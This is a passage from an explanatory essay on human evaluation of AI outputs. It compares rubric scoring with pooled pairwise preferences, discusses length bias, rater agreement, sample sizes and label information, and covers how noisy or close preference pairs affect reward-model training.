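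The pooled preferences put the two levels in the intended order about 91% of the time, even though raw agreement between two lawyers was only 55.3%. Each pair of levels in each task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 lawyers each have an independent 66.9% chance of choosing the intended document, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time.

Pooling didn't help the rubrics in the same way. Yang and colleagues point out that with more raters, the average rubric score converges on whatever the rubric measures, which may not be the intended quality. More lawyers would make the rubric's ranking more repeatable, but not necessarily more valid.

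The lawyers agreed moderately on rubric scores, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.442 in the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same document. Some of this agreement may come from differences between tasks, because the rubrics had from 2 to 26 criteria and some offered many more points than others. More than one lawyer gave preferences on the same documents in only three cases, too few to show which method produced more agreement on identical documents.

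Most of the criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. Yang and colleagues compared scores on the same criterion for documents at different levels, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent one received more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Rubric totals varied widely, so the ties didn't occur simply because every document scored close to full marks.

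GPT-5.4 graded the same documents, and its scores show how much the weights can matter. Harvey's rubrics add points for good features and subtract points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

| Level | Average points gained | Average points lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent documents gained the most points but also lost the most to penalties, and they ranked last. Removing the penalties raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent document above the intermediate one from 37% to 83%. For the human lawyers, it raised that share only from 57% to 63%, so penalties don't explain why their rubric scores ranked the documents so poorly.

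### Whether the lawyers preferred quality or length

One objection to JudgmentBench is that Harvey's experts didn't write the rubrics to detect these differences. If a criterion is whether a summary mentions a restriction on new debt, a thoughtful discussion of the restriction gets the same mark as a bare mention. Still, 67 of 84 sampled criteria (80%) matched at least one of the six qualities that Yang and colleagues had varied. Most of these 67 were about completeness, so the rubrics may still have been poor at measuring qualities such as nuance.

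Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer could have recovered the intended order just by choosing the longer one.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their comparisons again, after replacing the good or intermediate document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but now chose it 43.7% of the time.

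A simple model splits the original result into an advantage from length, $L$, and an advantage from everything else, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

With these figures, $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0, so about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. The confidence interval for this share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

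The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if length gave neither document an advantage. That is only about three percentage points above the 54.2% for rubrics, so length could explain most of the apparent advantage of preferences. The comparison is rough because the 57.0% comes from a selected set of pairs. Length may also have raised the rubric scores, since longer documents have more room to meet each criterion.

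The lawyers may also have had good reasons for preferring longer documents. A legal memo that considers more exceptions is usually longer, and the new versions may have contained useful extra analysis. The 66% figure shouldn't be read as the share of the preference that was bias, because the model relies on two questionable assumptions: that rewriting a document changes only its length, and that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it.

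It is also uncertain how much better the excellent documents were. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic, but the instructions to write an excellent document may not have produced one. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the higher-level document only 55.7% of the time. They may have been less impressed by length, but seven people are too few to tell.

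### Comparing outputs or scoring them separately

JudgmentBench changed two things at once. The lawyers gave one overall judgment instead of many separate ones, and they compared two documents instead of scoring one at a time. Evaluators can combine these choices in four ways:

| | One output at a time | Two outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | A score out of 5 | Holistic preference |
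| Separate criteria | Ordinary rubric | Comparison on each criterion |

A study of paintings helps isolate the effect of comparing items rather than scoring them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. The specialists first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

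The specialists agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for every score it received, so the comparisons contained much more information. Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they used equal numbers of judgments.

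They also converted each person's scores into choices between the same pairs of paintings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for choices based on scores. This test is fairer, and the difference is smaller. Agreement on the direct comparisons may also have been higher because the specialists had already studied the paintings.

This study suggests that comparing outputs can raise agreement even when the criteria stay the same, so the format may explain some of the difference in JudgmentBench. But the paintings were a mix of good, medium and poor, so the advantage might be different for paintings that were all good.

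The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while the scores took about 7. In JudgmentBench, comparing was faster than scoring, partly because three documents make only three pairs. With ten documents, there would be 45 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing them all would take 86 minutes, while scoring the ten documents would take 47. Evaluators can save time by comparing only some pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did by using half of them.

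Comparisons also don't show whether either output is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to rank the paintings and scores to place the ranking on a scale from 1 to 5. They set the scale using paintings that the specialists had scored similarly.

Few researchers have asked raters to compare AI outputs on separate criteria. Song and colleagues did something similar by having translators mark errors in two translations side by side, which produced more agreement than either of the other methods they tried.

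### Analytic and holistic marking in education

Long before AI, teachers faced the same choice between analytic marking, which gives separate marks for qualities such as argument and grammar, and holistic marking, which gives one mark for the whole piece. Yang and colleagues cite Jonsson and Svingby (2007) as evidence that markers who use rubrics can agree closely, because a rubric limits what they pay attention to. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues, which found that markers can reach high reliability by comparing pieces of work.

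The choice between the methods therefore depends on more than reliability. Yang and colleagues cite other research suggesting that comparisons can capture qualities that are hard to define in advance, such as creativity and persuasiveness. Rubrics record the reasons for each mark, which a student can use to improve and another teacher can check.

A rubric's total score can be reliable even when the scores on its individual criteria aren't. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters marking university-level answers in economics and medicine agreed more on the total score than on the individual criteria. Only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement.

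Adding up the criteria can have this effect because mistakes on different criteria partly cancel out. Suppose ten criteria measure the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.3. If each rater's mistakes are independent from one criterion to the next, the formula for averaged ratings gives the total a reliability of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.81$$

A teacher could use such a total to identify the weaker students but would have little basis for telling any of them which criterion they had failed. Developers who use a rubric to find out what a model does badly have the same problem.

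### When a rubric improves validity

A rubric improves validity when its author knows what a good output needs and can describe it precisely enough for raters to check. "Mentions the dose of ibuprofen" is a poor criterion, because raters will all pass an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. "Gives a maximum dose no higher than the one on the packet" is just as easy to agree on and measures something that matters to the patient. This criterion is especially useful if raters would otherwise forget to check the dose.

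A rubric for ranking strong outputs also needs criteria on which they differ. If every answer gives a safe dose, a criterion for safe dosing is still a valid safety check but doesn't help rank them. The ranking then depends on the few remaining criteria and their weights. If those criteria cover minor features that are easy to check, the rubric makes the labels repeatable but no better as a measure of quality. Mazeika and colleagues avoided detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and asked raters for one verdict on the whole project.

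Evaluators can test a rubric by checking its totals against evidence that doesn't depend on it. They could insert a serious error that no criterion covers and see whether the score falls. They could also look for pairs in which experts strongly prefer the output with the lower total, and ask why. If the experts point to a real fault, the evaluators can add a criterion for it and test the new rubric on different outputs. If the experts simply like longer answers, the rubric's ranking may be correct.

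Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, not replace them. Raters would see the criteria, compare two outputs on each one, and then choose the better output. This might keep raters from overlooking an important requirement while still letting them consider qualities the rubric omits. A good test would use documents of equal length and give the same pairs to two groups of lawyers, with only one group seeing the criteria. It should also include planted legal errors, so researchers could tell whether the criteria helped lawyers choose the better document or only made their choices more alike.

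## What agreement levels imply for coarse and fine-grained evaluation

When raters often disagree, ranking outputs takes more ratings but is still possible. The lawyers who agreed only 55% of the time still recovered most of the intended order once researchers pooled their preferences. Raters usually agree more on pass/fail verdicts, but these verdicts become less informative as failures become rare.

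### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Suppose evaluators compare two systems on many requests, with one rater per request and no ties. They want to know whether the first system's true win rate differs from 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to plan such tests around their power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of judgments needed is about

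$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true win rate minus 0.5. The standard normal values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

Rater noise pushes the win rate towards 50%. If one system is better on 70% of requests and raters always recognise the better response, its win rate is 70%. If raters are right only 70% of the time, its win rate falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, and detecting the difference takes about 300 judgments instead of 50. If every pair is equally hard, noise multiplies the number of judgments needed by roughly $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the kappa between two raters.

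| Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Judgments to detect a system that is better on 70% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50 |
| 71% | 0.42 | 120 |
| 58% | 0.16 | 300 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 490 |

Close systems are hard to rank even when raters agree perfectly. If one system is better on 55% of requests, evaluators still need about 780 requests to detect the difference. With a fixed number of judgments, it is usually better to judge new requests than to have several people judge the same ones, because extra raters don't reduce the variation between requests.

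*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied the 90% formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgments, the median win rate for the stronger model was 82%, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Lee thinks this is because clear comparisons attract more votes. But in 17.6% of the pairs, the stronger model won at most 60% of the time. Lee also left out ties, so the number of judgments needed may be higher.

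An inconclusive result may therefore mean that too few people voted, not that the models are equally good. Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one of the paper's examples, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies that 731 are needed. However, the confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be under 70 or many thousands.

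### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Pooling ratings works when raters make independent mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that individual lawyers were right 66.9% of the time. If 17 raters were each that accurate and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose the worse answer is longer in 20% of pairs, and raters' preference for length gives each of them only a 40% chance of choosing the better answer in those pairs. If they are right 73.6% of the time on the other pairs, their overall accuracy is still 66.9%.

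| Number of raters | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right when length misleads | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 40% | 66.9% |
| 17 | 98% | 20% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Going from 17 raters to an unlimited number makes the overall result slightly worse, because the majority is wrong more often on the misleading pairs.

Researchers have measured shared mistakes more often in automated judges than in people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain as much evidence as

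$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten language models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower figure for another panel.

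Pooling ratings also achieves little when raters share almost no preference. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), 15 people judged each pair of speech clips from four commercial systems. The majorities of two random halves of the 15 agreed only 53% of the time. For an older dataset with more audible flaws, the figure was 81%.

The larger a majority is, the more it can be trusted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 independent votes, each with a 70% chance of being right. Before anyone votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote splits 8–6, that chance falls to 84.5%, the same as for a 2–0 vote. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. In practice, a narrow split is also a sign that the pair was harder than usual, so the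 true chance is probably lower.

### The information in one label

Information theory provides a common scale for preferences and pass/fail verdicts. One bit is the information in a correct answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. If a rater chooses between two equally likely options and is right with probability $r$, the choice carries

$$1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

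bits. For a perfect pass/fail verdict, the information depends on how many outputs fail.

| Label | Information in bits |
|---|---|
| Choice that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Choice that is right 70% of the time | 0.12 |
| Choice that is right 60% of the time | 0.03 |
| Perfect verdict when half of outputs fail | 1.00 |
| Perfect verdict when 2% of outputs fail | 0.14 |
| Verdict that catches half of the failures, with no false alarms, when 2% of outputs fail | 0.06 |

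When only 2% of outputs fail, a perfect pass/fail verdict carries only slightly more information than a choice between two outputs that is right 70% of the time. If the rater misses half of the failures, the verdict carries less information than the choice.

Bits measure how much uncertainty a label removes, regardless of how much the answer matters, so a verdict that catches a dangerous dose of ibuprofen may be worth more than a thousand preferences about tone. However, a pass/fail verdict can't rank two outputs that both pass. If 2% of outputs fail, even perfect verdicts distinguish the outputs in fewer than 4% of randomly chosen pairs.

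Finer scales can carry more information even though raters agree on them less. Zhao and colleagues found that all five specialists agreed on 42.4% of comparisons between paintings, which had three possible answers, but agreed on a score out of 5 for only 5.7% of paintings. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also reports that finer labels lower agreement. Merging scores into "pass" and "fail" might raise agreement, but it can't add information. Evaluators can do this after collecting fine scores, but they can't recover distinctions that raters never recorded.

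### Which pairs to use for training

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a reward model only on pairs that raters agree about can leave "superficial learning opportunities", because raters agree most when one output is obviously worse. They made four training sets of 2,000 summary pairs each from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture that matched the full dataset, and one random sample.

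The reward model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also used Kendall's tau to compare the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
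| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

High-agreement pairs produced the best match on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. But the random sample matched about twice as well as the mixture on this measure, despite having almost the same spread of agreement. The correlations therefore seem to depend heavily on which 2,000 pairs a set happens to contain. The poor result for low-agreement pairs is more convincing, since that model did worst on every measure.

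Some close pairs may help in training a reward model, because the model has to learn how far apart two responses are. Unanimous votes show only that the gap is large.

More recent experiments mostly use automated scores to measure how close two responses are, and many train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), pairs with a small gap in score worked poorly, but pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest wasn't the best choice either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that wider gaps helped most when there was little data, so a developer with many labels has less reason to discard close pairs. *Less is More* (2025) reports that pairs one reward model scored far apart could be ambiguous by another's scores.

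In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training on preferences worked worse as the gap between the two responses narrowed, but results improved when the model learned to imitate the preferred response in the closest pairs. The preferences may still not have been informative, because if both responses were good, imitating the rejected one might have helped as much. Comparing the results of imitating each would settle the question.

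Recording ties is another way to keep close pairs without forcing a choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes extensions of the Bradley-Terry model in which ties are most likely when two responses have similar scores. In one version, a response has to overcome a fixed handicap to win. With a handicap of 0.5, raters would call a tie about 24% of the time when the scores are equal and 5% when they are three points apart. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties helps, but it used no dataset in which people had recorded them.

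### How much noise a reward model can tolerate

Random mistakes shrink preferences without reversing them. If someone swaps a random share $s$ of the labels, an output that had won with probability $p$ will now appear to win with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 30% of labels swapped, an 80% preference for one output becomes a 62% preference. A reward model with enough data can still learn which output is better, but it will underestimate the difference.

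Wu tested this by swapping labels in Anthropic's preference dataset. The smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the damage. That gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

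Mistakes on close pairs did much more harm than mistakes on clear ones. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Real raters who can't decide between two close responses choose either one, so their labels are noisy rather than consistently reversed and should do less harm.

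In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark, and 0.757 when half of its training labels were random. Randomizing half of the labels is less severe than swapping half of them, because a random choice between two options is right half of the time. Safety scores fell the least.

Real datasets may be noisy enough for this to matter. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimated error rates of 15% to 42% for open preference datasets. These estimates assume each pair has a correct label, which is doubtful when people disagree about taste. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small set of clean labels to correct a large noisy one, and points out that the error rate varies from pair to pair. For strong outputs, the hard part would be deciding what counts as a clean label.

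### What human agreement caps

Agreement between two people is not an upper limit on how often a model can match people's labels. If a rater is right with probability $r$ and a model with probability $m$, and their mistakes are independent, the model will match the rater's label with probability

$$mr + (1-m)(1-r)$$

For the experts who agreed on 71% of pairs of research reports, $r$ would be about 82% if all pairs were equally hard. A model that was right 90% of the time would then match a single expert's label 76% of the time, and a perfect model would match it 82% of the time. So $r$ limits a model's measured accuracy against single labels, but not its true accuracy. A model can become more accurate than the individual raters it learned from, because training combines many of their labels.

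*TripScore* (2025) uses a version of this formula for three options. Its model matched people's labels 60.3% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 68.9%. The conversion treats whatever the raters have in common as the truth, so it can't correct for a bias they share.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result that doesn't require every pair to be equally hard. If raters tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed a limit calculated from their agreement. For a large group with 71% agreement, the limit is about 84%, the square root of 0.71. A model with a true accuracy above 84% would be more accurate than the average rater.

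Pooling several people's labels raises the cap on how closely a judge can agree with them. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an automated judge's weighted kappa with the majority label of four people was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of them. *ReFigBench* (2026) found that a judge matched people's choices between reconstructed figures 72.4% of the time, while people matched each other 59.1% of the time. The judge's rate excludes ties, which were frequent, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

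The cap also depends on why raters disagree. For *TASTE* (2026), professional designers compared images from four AI image generators, with five designers judging each pair. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. *TASTE* calculates that a model could match the majority at most 76.7% of the time if it gets every unanimous and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 splits. It treats any accuracy above 78% as suspicious.

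A perfect model might match the designers' majority on more than 78% of pairs, or on far fewer. If every pair were equally hard and each designer chose the better image 69.5% of the time, about 16% of votes would be 5–0, 39% would be 4–1 and 45% would be 3–2, which is close to the actual figures. A perfect model would then match the majority 83% of the time. But if all the 3–2 splits came from pairs on which the designers chose at random, random choice would also have produced some of the 4–1 and 5–0 votes. The designers would then have chosen at random on about 75% of pairs, and a perfect model would match only about 63% of majorities.

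*TASTE* also seems to set its human baseline too high. It reports 61.1% accuracy for its model and 74.1% for a single designer. The designer's score is supposed to measure agreement with the other four designers, but the formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, and with half credit when the other four split evenly, the score is about 60%, so the model was probably about as good as one designer at predicting the others' preferences.

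### Coarse verdicts only

Evaluators could stop ranking outputs and ask only whether each one is acceptable, which is enough for many decisions. A hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot answer patients needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice, and a slightly better writing style wouldn't make up for giving such advice more often. Evaluators can also compare acceptability results from different years because the standard is fixed, whereas a win rate depends on which system the outputs are compared against.

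The main problem is that verdicts stop distinguishing systems once nearly every output passes. Evaluators need about 55 outputs per system to detect a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25% with 80% power, but about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, even with perfect raters. Raters who miss most errors may also report a low failure rate for a system that fails often.

### An error check followed by a ranking

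Evaluators could instead check every output for errors and rank only those that pass. An attractive style then can't compensate for a dangerous mistake, and raters don't have to weigh the two against each other.

Suppose five systems answer the question about a sprained ankle. Three raters check each answer for two errors: a maximum dose higher than the one on the packet, and no warning for people who take blood thinners. If any rater reports an error, someone rereads the answer.

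| Answer | Raters who reported too high a dose | Raters who reported a missing warning | Result of rereading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Not needed | Pass |
| B | 1 | 0 | The dose is too high | Fail |
| C | 0 | 0 | Not needed | Pass |
| D | 0 | 1 | The warning is in the last sentence | Pass |
| E | 0 | 0 | Not needed | Pass |

A majority vote would have passed B. If each rater independently notices 60% of such errors, at least two of the three will notice a given error 65% of the time, and at least one will 94% of the time. Voting is therefore a poor way to combine error reports when someone can check the text.

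Thirty new raters then compare each pair of the remaining answers, for 180 judgments in total.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A and C | 17–13 |
| A and D | 24–6 |
| A and E | 25–5 |
| C and D | 23–7 |
| C and E | 24–6 |
| D and E | 16–14 |

The four wide margins are statistically significant even after correcting for six comparisons. The evaluators can report that A and C are better than D and E, but not which answer is best. If A's true win rate against C is 17/30, or about 57%, it would take about 440 judgments to detect the difference reliably, so it may be more sensible to report two groups.

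An answer with a serious error that the first stage missed could still rank highly. If C tells the reader to go running the next day and nobody checked for that, C will be in the top group. Raters in the second stage should be able to report errors and send an answer back, and evaluators should plant some errors to measure how many go undetected.

*TASTE* suggests that the first stage may not be the easier one. Besides ranking the images, designers marked each one as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 to 0.17 for these marks, slightly lower than the roughly 0.19 for the rankings. One designer marked 3% of images as having major hallucinations, while another marked 26%.

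The definitions may explain much of this disagreement. A minor hallucination was something "changed or different from intention but still related", which raters can interpret differently. For more than half of the images, raters disagreed only about whether there was a minor hallucination or none. Asking whether the image misspells the company's name would be a better error check. Evaluators should test agreement on each check before using it to exclude anything.

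### Many pooled comparisons

Pooling comparisons from many raters is the most promising design when the differences are real but hard to describe. Raters don't need to agree on a rubric, and small individual tendencies can add up to a clear result. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, found that the ranking became stable with about 100 to 200 raters, although small gaps between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

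A stable ranking may still not measure quality. If raters share a preference for longer outputs, repeated sampling will reproduce it as reliably as a preference for better ones. Evaluators can check for this bias by comparing outputs of similar length or by planting errors in the more attractive ones.

*SoK* raises a different objection to the success of pooling in JudgmentBench. JudgmentBench's instructions raised or lowered all of a document's qualities together, whereas real legal answers often differ in which issues they cover. If one answer is stronger on tax and another on employment law, the pooled preference will partly depend on which lawyers took part.

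### The full distribution of votes

Evaluators can also keep every vote instead of reducing each pair to a winner. This preserves the difference between a 51–49 split and a 95–5 split, and lets a reward model learn to predict the share of people who prefer a response. *TASTE* trains its model on each designer's vote separately, on the grounds that this gives about five times as much independent training signal per pair as a combined label. If a developer later wants to serve a particular group of users, the votes may show what that group prefers.

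With only a few raters, however, the distribution is mostly noise. If 80% of people prefer one output, five randomly chosen raters will still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one measure, the best number of raters per item for the DICES conversations rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits. Few projects could collect that many ratings for every output.

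Even a precise distribution doesn't show whether the minority has a stable preference. *TASTE* argues that its designers were not divided into factions, because there were few cycles in which a majority preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But two factions can exist without producing any cycles. If three designers rank the images A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A, the majority always follows the order of the three. Asking some designers to judge the same pairs twice would better test whether they have lasting differences in taste.
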